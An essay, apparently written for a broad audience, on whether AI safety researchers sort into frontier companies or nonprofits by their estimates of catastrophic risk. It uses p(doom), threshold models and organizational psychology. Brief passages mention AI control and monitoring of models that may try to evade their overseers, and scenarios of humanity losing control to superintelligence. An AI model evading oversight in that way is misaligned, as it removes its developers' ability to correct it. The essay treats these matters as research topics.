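# How AI safety researchers are sorted across organizations by their view of the risk

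## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Its researchers disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Some work at frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general AI models. Others work for independent nonprofits, which do safety research or advocacy and don't train frontier models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is one of the oldest of these nonprofits.

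According to a common story, researchers who think catastrophe is fairly unlikely take jobs at AI companies, and those who think it likely go to nonprofits. If the story is true, anyone who asks people at one organization what they believe hears a local opinion and mistakes it for the field's. Researchers choosing an employer, funders, and officials who have just been briefed by one company's staff would want to know whether it is.

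### Three claims in one

The story bundles together three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false:

1. Lower estimates of the risk cluster at frontier companies and higher ones at independent nonprofits.
2. Because of this clustering, the internal consensus of any one organization (the view that most of its staff hold, whether or not the organization has published it) is unrepresentative of the field.
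3. Sorting people by opinion widens the disagreement between organizations more than it moves the distribution of opinion in the field as a whole.

Nobody can take the clustering for granted in late 2026. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and once worked at MIRI, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. These figures don't refute the claim either, because it compares averages. A company whose staff averaged 15% would still be at the low end if nonprofit staff averaged 50%.

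A gap between average risk estimates is not enough to show that organizations have an unrepresentative consensus. Suppose company staff average 15% and nonprofit staff 25%, but individual estimates in both groups range from 1% to 80%. The estimates cluster slightly, but neither group has much of a consensus that could mislead its members. Conversely, companies and nonprofits might have identical averages while individual companies differ sharply from one another, and then each company's consensus would be a poor guide to the field. The field may also have no common view for an organization to represent. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with people in the field, found no consensus on what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Some interviewees blamed an overreliance on theoretical argument, and some blamed support for the leading AI companies, which they thought had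 contributed to a race.

The claim about widening disagreement is partly arithmetic. Suppose two employers each have 50 researchers, 25 who put the risk at 5% and 25 who put it at 40%, so each staff averages 22.5%. If the researchers then move so that everyone works with people who share their estimate, the two averages become 5% and 40%. The gap between the organizations grows from zero to 35 points, although nobody has changed their mind and the field's average is still 22.5%. As long as sorting only moves people between employers, the claim can hardly fail. It becomes an empirical question if working among like-minded colleagues changes what people think, or if people with certain views leave the field.

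### The probability of catastrophe and the difficulty of alignment

The examples so far have treated "the risk" as a single number. Researchers usually mean p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) describes p(doom) as insiders' shorthand for a best guess, and notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Two researchers who agree about everything except the definition could therefore report 5% and 30%.

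Published estimates of the probability of AI doom cover nearly the whole scale. In Scribner's collection, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about AI for years, gave 10% to 20% and told CNN that anybody who offers such a figure is making a wild guess.

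Different deadlines and conditions also make estimates hard to compare. Hubinger's figure covers the next ten years, and many others have no date. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without more robust alignment; Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* has the full remark. This prediction is conditional, so it can't be read as a high p(doom) without knowing how likely Christiano thinks it is that humanity will build superintelligence that way.

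Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make very capable AI systems do what their developers intend. Most of these systems don't exist yet. In a follow-up that International Business Times quoted in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger called the risk from current models "low" and said he worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Alignment difficulty is only one factor in p(doom). Scribner describes two broad routes to catastrophe: people losing control of AI and people using it as a weapon. Alignment alone would not prevent the second, because a perfectly aligned system could still obey a murderous owner.

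An invented researcher, Lena, shows how far the two can come apart. Lena thinks alignment is solvable. If developers take the time to do it properly, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. She doubts they will take the time, because each company expects a rival to get there anyway if it slows down, and because, as NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* reports of the race, some people fear that rivals would secretly break even a mutual agreement. Lena gives 60% to a reckless race, and 50% to catastrophe if there is one. Her p(doom) is

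0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32,

or 32%. Someone who asked her only about alignment would write her down as an optimist. Reverse her opinions, so that she thinks superintelligence would very probably be fatal (90%) but that governments will very probably stop anyone from building it (also 90%), and her p(doom) falls to 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, if she sees no other source of risk.

The clustering claim depends partly on which of the two numbers people act on when they choose a job. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a post in the field's online forums, argues that if alignment is very hard, humanity must shut down AI development or probably die, and that if it is less hard, people should mostly work on alignment. By that logic Lena belongs on a technical team, quite possibly at a company, despite her p(doom) of 32%. If many researchers are like Lena, the companies could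 employ most of the people who think alignment is tractable and still have an average p(doom) no lower than the nonprofits'. A survey that asked only for p(doom) would then miss the clustering by views on alignment difficulty.

The same post also warns against picturing just two camps. It describes a group whose p(doom) is much lower than that of MIRI's leadership but higher than that of newer optimists, who think more about current neural networks.

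### The kinds of organization

"Company" and "nonprofit" are also coarse categories. Company safety teams study and test their own employer's models, usually with access that outsiders don't get. Technical nonprofits do comparable work without a frontier model of their own. METR, for instance, measures what new models can do. Advocacy groups try to change law and public opinion, and some want development to stop outright, as David Krueger of the nonprofit Evitable told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). MIRI did technical research for many years and now campaigns to halt development. Academic groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, depend largely on grants. Funders help decide which other organizations can hire. The best known, Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving. People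 move between all of these kinds of organizations. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote reports on power-seeking AI while at Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude, which sets out the character the company wants the model to have, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*.

An average over "nonprofits" would therefore mix Krueger's staff with people whose job is running evaluations and who may have no settled opinion on a halt. If the clustering is strong, it would be worth checking whether the advocacy groups alone produce it.

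### How two organizations come to report different views

If a survey found that a company's staff put the risk at 10% and a nonprofit's staff put it at 40%, the difference could have arisen in four ways.

In the common story, sorting happens at entry. People with different estimates of the risk take different jobs, and nobody's estimate changes. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that helping frontier companies with their research would be one of the gravest mistakes a person can make, because none of them is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment. An engineer convinced by this never applies, so the company has one fewer pessimist among its applicants.

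Employers also do some of the choosing. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay on how the field selects its research problems, describes a hypothetical chief executive who wants to win the race and consults two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other has a model that, read loosely, allows racing, and the chief executive adopts it as company doctrine. The essay presents this scenario as a model of what happens, without data. But a company with such a doctrine would presumably find it easier to hire people who shared it.

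Attrition means that people with certain views leave an organization or the field. It need not produce the pattern in the story, because worried people who leave one company may raise the average level of worry at the next. NDTV reports that Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo both quit OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns. Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, but Leike went to Anthropic, another frontier company. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times reports that they left partly because of the debate over AI's dangers. People also leave on principle over issues other than extinction. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that, according to NDTV, permitted "killer drones".

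Influence is a change in people's views that comes from where they work and whom they work with. For example, a researcher who puts the risk at 30% might join a company, spend three years among colleagues who put it at 10%, and come to put it at 15%, perhaps without noticing the influence. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours warns in its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that such jobs might make it harder to think objectively about risks, but this warning is not a measurement of the effect. Influence could also raise a researcher's estimate. Company staff see models before the public does, and a researcher who found an unreleased model alarming would revise their estimate upward.

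Limits on what staff say in public can also make two organizations' reported views differ when their private views are identical. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press and express fear in private, according to Axios. Most limits are probably milder than that suggests. Carlsmith says in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he shared the text with the communications staff of both employers before publishing it, and that he speaks only for himself. Companies may also have reason to overstate the risk. The Los Angeles Times reports that cynics suspect the big companies of talking up the danger to attract regulation that would keep new competitors out. Advocacy groups have their own reasons not to sound relaxed.

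### Evidence from other workplaces

Organizational psychologists have studied a general version of this sorting for decades. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe Benjamin Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model, in which organizations attract people who resemble their existing members, select from among them, and lose those who don't fit. As this cycle repeats, an organization's staff become psychologically alike. Temple University's *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* describes research on how particular personality traits contribute to this process, and identifies two outcomes to track over time, growing similarity within organizations and growing difference between them. A test of the claim about widening disagreement also needs to track both.

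The best-known test, *Personality and organizations* by Schneider, Smith and colleagues, analysed about 13,000 managers from 142 organizations in the United States and found that personality differed significantly between organizations. In a sample that size even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the organizations differed much. The study was presented as a test of both Schneider's model and the research on how organizations socialize their members. Sorting and socialization predict the same result, so the finding can't distinguish between them. Personality is also quite different from an estimate of extinction risk, which an argument or a new model might change quickly.

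A smaller study, *Do People Make the Place?*, looked only at entry and found less. It compared people who had job offers from the same two organizations, grouped by which offer they took. Of the needs measured, the two groups differed only in their need for achievement, which the paper describes as weak support for the idea that people choose employers who match them. But everyone in the sample had already applied to both organizations. If most sorting happens earlier, when people decide where to apply, this design would miss it, as it would miss an engineer who never applies to a frontier company.

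A single survey on one day would not be enough to tell the four routes apart among safety researchers. Sorting at entry should show in what new recruits believe in their first week, while influence would show as a gradual change in the same people's answers over the years. Testing for attrition would require risk estimates from people who left. Testing for limits on speech would require comparing what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names. Surveys don't always make even the simplest comparison, which is by employer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) was designed to compare safety researchers, AI researchers and AI engineers. These groups are occupations, and a single frontier company employs people in all three.

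## Choosing where to work, given an estimate of the risk

If the usefulness of a job depends on how hard alignment is, researchers who disagree about the difficulty should also disagree about which job to take. They could therefore sort themselves by opinion even if they were all careful and public-spirited.

### A threshold for joining a company

A hypothetical researcher who wants only to reduce the risk has two job offers. One is on a frontier company's safety team, and the other is outside, perhaps in policy, advocacy or independent research. Alignment could be moderately hard, in which case patient engineering on the newest models would probably solve it, or very hard, in which case it would need ideas nobody has yet or far more time than the companies plan to take. The values below are invented and represent units of good done per year.

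| | If alignment is moderately hard | If alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Company work | 3 | 0.5 |
| Outside work | 1 | 2 |

If q is the researcher's probability of "very hard", the expected value of company work is 3(1 − q) + 0.5q, or 3 − 2.5q. The expected value of outside work is (1 − q) + 2q, or 1 + q. The two are equal when 3.5q = 2, so the researcher should join the company if q is below about 0.57 and stay outside if it is higher.

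A threshold like this can divide people sharply. Suppose ten researchers all accept the table, and their values of q run from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. The six with the lowest values join the company and the other four stay outside. The average q is 30% among those who join and 80% among those who don't, although all ten want the same thing and reason in the same way.

The threshold depends on only two differences. Let A be the advantage of company work if alignment is moderately hard (3 − 1 = 2), and B the advantage of outside work if alignment is very hard (2 − 0.5 = 1.5). The threshold is A / (A + B), so multiplying all four values by ten leaves it unchanged, but changing only one of them can change it a lot.

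| Change to the original values | A | B | Join if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| Company work is worth 5, not 3, if alignment is moderately hard | 4 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Company work is worth 2, not 3, if alignment is moderately hard | 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Outside work is worth 4, not 2, if alignment is very hard | 2 | 3.5 | 0.36 |
| Company work does harm (−3) if alignment is very hard | 2 | 5 | 0.29 |

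There is no threshold if the same kind of work is worth more in both cases. Everyone should join a company if company work is worth more, however pessimistic they are, and nobody should if outside work is worth more.

Differences in skill also weaken the sorting. Suppose engineers' company work is worth 5 if alignment is moderately hard, which makes their threshold 0.73. Suppose also that policy specialists' outside work is worth 2 and 4, twice the original values, which makes their threshold 0.22. With one engineer and one policy specialist at each of the ten levels of q, the average estimate is 29.4% at the company and 66.8% outside. The gap has shrunk from 50 points to about 37, and the groups now overlap, since an engineer whose estimate is 65% works at the company while a policy specialist whose estimate is 25% works outside.

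The model also depends on a researcher's estimate of alignment difficulty, q, rather than on p(doom). Lena, whose p(doom) is 32%, has a low q and should join a company, while her counterpart, whose p(doom) is 9%, has a high q and should work outside one. If a survey recorded only their p(doom), the researcher with the higher figure would be the one at a company, which is the reverse of the common story.

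### Marginal effort on an S-curve

The values in the table came from nowhere. One argument about where the value of technical work comes from leads to a different kind of sorting. Suppose that the chance of success, p, follows a logistic curve in the total effort x that people put into the problem:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), so a small project that raises x by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to a 50% chance of success, 0.9 points to a 10% or 90% chance, and 0.1 points to a 1% or 99% chance. Extreme optimists and extreme pessimists should therefore both see little value in one more technical researcher, since the optimists think the problem will probably be solved anyway and the pessimists think it probably won't be.

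The image comes from MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. An investor asks a security expert to advise a start-up whose trading drones are badly insecure, hoping to raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that progress on such a project multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. Tactful advice might cut the odds against success fivefold, from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She would give up on this project, but thinks one that starts at 15% could be worth the trouble. The same fivefold improvement would raise 15% to about 47%.

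Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity" applied the idea to humanity's survival and drew a different lesson from it. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises it as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right goal is to maximize the log odds of survival. The reply grants both claims for the sake of argument but objects to the slogan as demotivating. The choice of measure matters more than the slogan for deciding what to work on. In log odds, a fivefold improvement in the odds counts the same whatever the starting point, so a researcher who thinks survival almost impossible has as much reason to do technical work as one who puts it at 15%. In plain probability, that improvement adds about 0.0004 percentage points for the first researcher and about 32 for the second. Two equally pessimistic researchers could therefore make opposite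 career choices because they measure progress differently.

The S-curve alone gives no reason to prefer either kind of employer. If a technical job at a company moves x twice as far as one at a nonprofit, it is about twice as valuable wherever the field is on the curve. The curve does matter to the choice between technical work and attempts to change the situation altogether, such as a campaign for an enforced halt. Extreme pessimists would move into advocacy, while extreme optimists would work on some other problem and so would not appear in surveys of safety researchers. If companies have most of the technical jobs, their staff would come from the middle of the range rather than the optimistic end.

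Two researchers can also give a survey the same probability while placing the field at different points on the curve. One says 50% because she thinks the field is in the middle of the curve, where the slope is 0.25. The other says 50% because he thinks alignment is either so easy that the chance of success is 99% or so hard that it is 1%, and he can't tell which. The slope is about 0.01 in both of his cases, so an extra researcher is worth about a twenty-fifth as much to him as to her.

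### Pessimists who join companies

Carlsmith's November 2025 essay on leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the common story. He puts a double-digit probability on AI destroying humanity's entire future. He doesn't think Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He spent much of a year working on such a plan, and the most promising one he could describe amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. He also believes he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical member of Anthropic's staff or leadership.

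His reasons for joining are mostly about this particular job. He thinks his background suits him to work on Claude's constitution, and he wants to learn how his rather abstract ideas about alignment would work in practice. He takes seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, so better instructions wouldn't help much. But he thinks the content of the instructions may matter for other risks, such as people using AI to seize power. In the threshold model's terms, he values this company job quite highly even if alignment is very hard, so B is small or negative and a high q needn't keep him out. Nobody else can work out how small B is, because he chose not to explain what he thought he could achieve elsewhere.

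Another reason for a pessimist to join is that a worse company might otherwise lead. Carlsmith says he feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, though he adds that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. He also thinks some competitors would carry on whatever anyone else did, so a company couldn't end the race by setting an example. Many company employees seem to share that worry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development, saying that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

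Concern about a worse rival can reverse the expected sorting. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if a careful company leads and 3% if a careless one does, while a pessimist says 50% and 70%. If joining the careful company makes it one percentage point more likely to lead, the optimist has reduced the risk by 0.01 points and the pessimist, by his own estimates, has reduced it by 0.2. The pessimist has twenty times as much reason to join. (This assumes that joining doesn't also speed up the race, which is just what opponents of company jobs say it does.)

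Worried researchers also differ on whether to stay. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger, Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one, so a belief that the problem is nearly solved is evidently not why he works there.

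A researcher who thinks the risk is high might even prefer to work at a careless company. In a scenario that safety researchers have debated online, about ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment, and the rest of the company only claims to care. The ten can't demand much, but they could monitor how colleagues use the models internally or collect evidence of danger, as long as letting them do so is less trouble than firing them. One more such person would make less difference at a company that already employs dozens. Sceptics answer that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work, and that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would probably lack the political skill to get much done. But if the scenario is roughly right, some of the most worried researchers probably work at the companies they trust least.

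### The case against company jobs

A forum post calls helping frontier companies with their research one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. It argues that most of the safety work itself either helps companies keep scaling up their models or gives them an excuse to, so its case doesn't depend on safety researchers being forced to build more powerful models. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This alignment technique also turned language models into chatbots that companies could sell.

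80,000 Hours accepts that the technique has arguably sped up the field, but guesses that much alignment research still lowers the risk on balance. It judges jobs by role rather than by employer. In its view, most roles at a frontier company mainly make the company more successful, which leaves everyone less time to prepare, but roles in safety research, governance and information security may do more good than harm. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, because a company presumably expects the person it hires to do the job better than the next candidate would, and doing harmful work better causes more harm.

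The forum post also doubts that people can change a company from within. It argues that new recruits have little influence, companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and an employee can usually blow the whistle only once. It also rejects the idea that people need company jobs to learn the trade, because anyone good enough to get one is probably good enough to do useful research elsewhere. It recommends policy work above all, but it also recommends technical nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research to machine learning engineers. People who follow its advice could therefore do much the same work outside the companies as people do inside them.

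The post expresses doubt that one more researcher would improve a company's odds of success by much. One critic answered that raising humanity's chances from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. Counting only the eight billion or so people now alive, that increase would save 800,000 lives in expectation. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show whether a researcher would raise the chances or lower them by speeding up the race, and lowering them by the same amount would lose as many lives. Readers will judge the exchange by whether they think company safety work can solve the problem at all, which is close to estimating q. The case against company jobs is therefore most persuasive to people who already think alignment is very hard, and that would produce sorting even if everybody read the same essays.

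Some of the other objections don't depend on q, and Carlsmith answers several of them:

- Someone who wants governments to restrain AI development should work outside the companies being restrained. He supports restraint, but says that much of its purpose is to buy time for safety research, and that companies can help bring it about by sharing credible evidence of danger.
- Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, which encourages groupthink and leaves the field dependent on one institution. He thinks this is a real problem and admits that he is adding to it.
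- Company staff can't speak freely. He agreed with Anthropic that it would approve only what he writes about his work there, and he says he would regard being unable to write as he wants as a strong reason to leave.

One commenter wrote that Carlsmith's essay reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another reader thought Carlsmith simply weighed the arguments differently. Both comments suggest that a researcher's worries are a poor predictor of where they work.

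### Optimists who prefer independence

Some people who think catastrophe unlikely also have good reasons to avoid companies. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a company's safety team, gives several unrelated to p(doom). Researchers at companies mostly speed up existing work, whereas someone at a university or a small nonprofit may be able to choose an unpopular question. Most of the promising safety agendas started outside the frontier companies, which took them up later. In the essay's example, Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to evade its overseers.

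Outside evaluators can also say openly that a company was wrong to release a model. An extra applicant to a company safety team may add little, because many more people want these jobs than the companies can hire. Someone who thought alignment was only moderately hard could accept all of these points. The writer took the company job anyway, so the list is at least not a rationalization for staying outside.

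The advantages of company research are also of uncertain value. The same essay lists unreleased models, computing power and experimental infrastructure as benefits, but one reader replied that the infrastructure helps mainly with experiments too big to run elsewhere, and that small experiments are more of a nuisance to run inside a company. The 3 in the first table is therefore probably too high for a researcher who runs small experiments.

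### Pay, equity, computing power and status

Salaries could produce the same clustering even if no one considered where their work would do the most good. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% may see little reason to turn down a better-paid job, while one who puts it at 40% may feel that money shouldn't decide the matter. If companies pay more, they will hire more researchers with low estimates. In the comments on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, one reader says that money and status are the main reasons to work at a frontier company.

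The pay gap is probably large, though good figures are scarce. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, and compared this with the $184,000 that Open Philanthropy's fifth-highest earner received in 2023. The commenter later withdrew the claim that $184,000 was a ceiling on pay at Open Philanthropy, because the figure came from the accounts of only one of its two legal entities.

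Equity complicates the choice because it ties an employee's wealth to the company's success. Carlsmith acknowledged this conflict of interest but decided to accept equity for the time being, because he could donate some of the money and because he also cares about security, freedom in later career choices and perhaps raising children. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion thought that equity biased him very little compared with his social surroundings and his stable, high-status job. Another employee, who had made a binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, said that the company matches such donations. The match is three to one on up to half of the equity for relatively early employees, and one to one on up to a quarter for later ones, according to this employee. High pay is partly an altruistic reason to join for someone who plans to give the money to safety research.

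Computing power adds to the value of company work insofar as it lets a researcher do better safety work, but it is a private benefit, like extra salary, insofar as the researcher simply enjoys training large models. Status is at least as hard to classify, since working for a well-known employer is flattering and also makes officials more likely to listen.

Both company staff and nonprofit theorists may talk themselves into convenient beliefs about alignment. People at companies have a motive to think that ordinary engineering will solve it, because then they can enjoy their jobs without guilt. Theorists at nonprofits may also be biased, since the theoretical work they find interesting matters more if engineering fails.

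The best way to separate the explanations would be to ask people for their estimates before they apply anywhere, then follow those who later get both a company offer and an outside offer with similar pay. If q still predicted which offer they took, money couldn't be the whole explanation. Asking this early would also include people who never apply for a company job, whom the earlier study of job offers from two organizations missed.

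A change in pay would also help test the model. In the original model, a company pay rise that a researcher values at 0.5 units moves the threshold from 0.57 to 0.71. It should attract people whose q lies between those figures but not change the decision of someone at 95%. If a rise instead brought in recruits from the whole range of opinion, that would be evidence against the threshold model. The timing of departures could also be informative. 80,000 Hours says that some people stay in these jobs longer than they think they should because of the pay, and equity usually vests over several years. If money keeps worried employees at companies, more of them should resign just after large blocks of equity vest.

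To run the test for computing power, a funder could give independent researchers the models and hardware that company teams have, without raising their salaries. Anyone who had wanted a company job only to run experiments would then have little reason to take one.

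## Reading an organization's published position before applying

Most applicants know little about what their future colleagues think, but they can read what the organization has published about how hard alignment is and what it plans to do. These documents probably cause some of the sorting by themselves, because a researcher who thinks the plan is a mistake may not apply. They are a less reliable guide to what the staff believe.

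### How a stated goal selects people

*The People Make the Place* (1987) sets out Benjamin Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model, a cycle that starts when a founder's goals attract people who find them worthwhile. Under this model, a company founded to do safety research on the newest AI systems would attract people who expect such research to work, and those people would then interview the next applicants. Schneider also warned that an organization whose members have become too similar may fail to adapt when circumstances change.

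The 1998 test on managers, which used a personality questionnaire, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, couldn't separate sorting from socialization, so it can't show that a stated goal attracted anyone. Managers also resembled others in the same industry, so some of the likeness among colleagues may come from the line of work rather than the employer. Managers may also be more alike than the rest of the staff because they have usually passed several rounds of selection.

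### Anthropic's scenarios and its policy on pausing

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, the alignment techniques of 2023 are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic gave no probabilities, saying only that a wide range of scenarios was plausible and that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful systems reliably behave well.

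Anthropic planned a portfolio of research that would be useful in every scenario. If alignment turned out to be easy, the research would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner. In the intermediate scenario, where Anthropic expected safety research to matter most, it would find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. If alignment turned out to be impossible, the company would collect evidence of this and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. All of this required frontier models, because Anthropic believed that many of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level. It acknowledged that such research could also speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

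This position should appeal to experimentalists who don't know how hard alignment is and want to find out. It would put off people already convinced of the pessimistic scenario, who would see the company as building something they already consider dangerous to test whether it is.

In September 2023 Anthropic turned part of the plan into a set of rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level.

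Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Applicants who care about the pledge should read that appendix first.

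Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of the new version why the old one had become hard to keep. The capability levels were more ambiguous than expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Government action had been slow. It might also be impossible for one company alone to provide some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate list of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

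The organization gave these reasons for changing its plan, but its published view of how hard alignment is stayed the same. A researcher who joined because of the pledge has lost a reason to stay, while someone who always thought that pausing alone would let a worse company take the lead may now be more willing to apply.

### Learning from weaker systems at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each base their plans on a claim about how AI will progress. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to arrive in a sudden jump. For that reason it initially held back GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next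 one safe is to release the current one and learn from how people use it.

OpenAI is more guarded about the difficulty of alignment, and warns against assuming that present training methods will produce aligned systems by default. It believes more intelligent models can help align superintelligence, but says this is unproven. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company would work to reduce the risks and might restrict the model to trusted users or controlled settings. This position should attract people who like working on products that millions use and who think real use exposes faults no laboratory would find. It would put off people who expect the decisive failure to come from a system unlike earlier ones, because lessons from those might not apply.

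Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give Google DeepMind's version in more detail. They assume that AI can surpass human ability, that very powerful systems could plausibly exist by 2030, and that AI could speed up AI research. They also assume "approximate continuity", which means that general capabilities won't leap far ahead without a comparable increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time. If one step led from a chatbot to a system that made all human labour obsolete, they think they would very likely have missed some major problem.

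Shah and colleagues' plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals, with AI systems helping people judge answers they could not check alone. For instance, two copies of a model might look for flaws in each other's answers while a person acts as judge. The second is designed for the case where the first has failed. Developers treat the model like an employee who may be disloyal, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues prefer methods that fit today's training process, since time may be short, and describe the plan as a roadmap rather than a solution.

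The two companies also disagree about how far a developer can rely on experience. OpenAI gives most weight to learning from deployment, although it too wants to act before risks fully materialize. Shah and colleagues accept that approach for most risks but reject it for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because waiting to observe one would be too dangerous.

Google DeepMind's approach would suit engineers who expect fairly continuous progress and want their methods ready soon. It offers theorists less, because the paper describes theoretical work such as agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) as worth investing in but outside the company's main approach. The paper also leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, so researchers who think those risks are the whole problem probably have a reason to work elsewhere.

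### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI's published view of the difficulty is much more definite. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It argued that people understand far too little about aligning systems smarter than themselves, and that most of the field doesn't work on the core difficulties. It included itself in this criticism because its own research push from 2017 to 2020 had largely failed. By December MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research internationally.

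*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares, argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. The claim is conditional, so it does not imply that alignment is impossible in principle. MIRI's strategy update says that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

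MIRI wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. According to its December 2025 fundraising post, it works on how to halt development, from general plans down to the details, and discusses the problem with policymakers (MIRI, 2025). Its governance staff have also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes to halt dangerous advances in capability while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. In the strategy update, MIRI called such efforts very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

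This position would attract people who share MIRI's view of the difficulty, but only some of them could get a job there, because the vacancies MIRI describes are mostly in communications and governance. A machine learning engineer who agreed with the whole book might find no suitable role, and MIRI says it often sends researchers and engineers to Redwood Research instead. Someone running a survey could then find a committed pessimist at Redwood and conclude that the most pessimistic researchers don't work at MIRI, when that person was at Redwood only because MIRI had no suitable vacancy.

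The position would put off people who see value in incremental safety work. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky regards everything short of total prohibition as meaningless, including model evaluations and interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally). Donors may sort themselves too. After changing its plan, MIRI didn't know how many funders of its alignment research would pay for communications and policy.

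### Whether applicants respond to such signals

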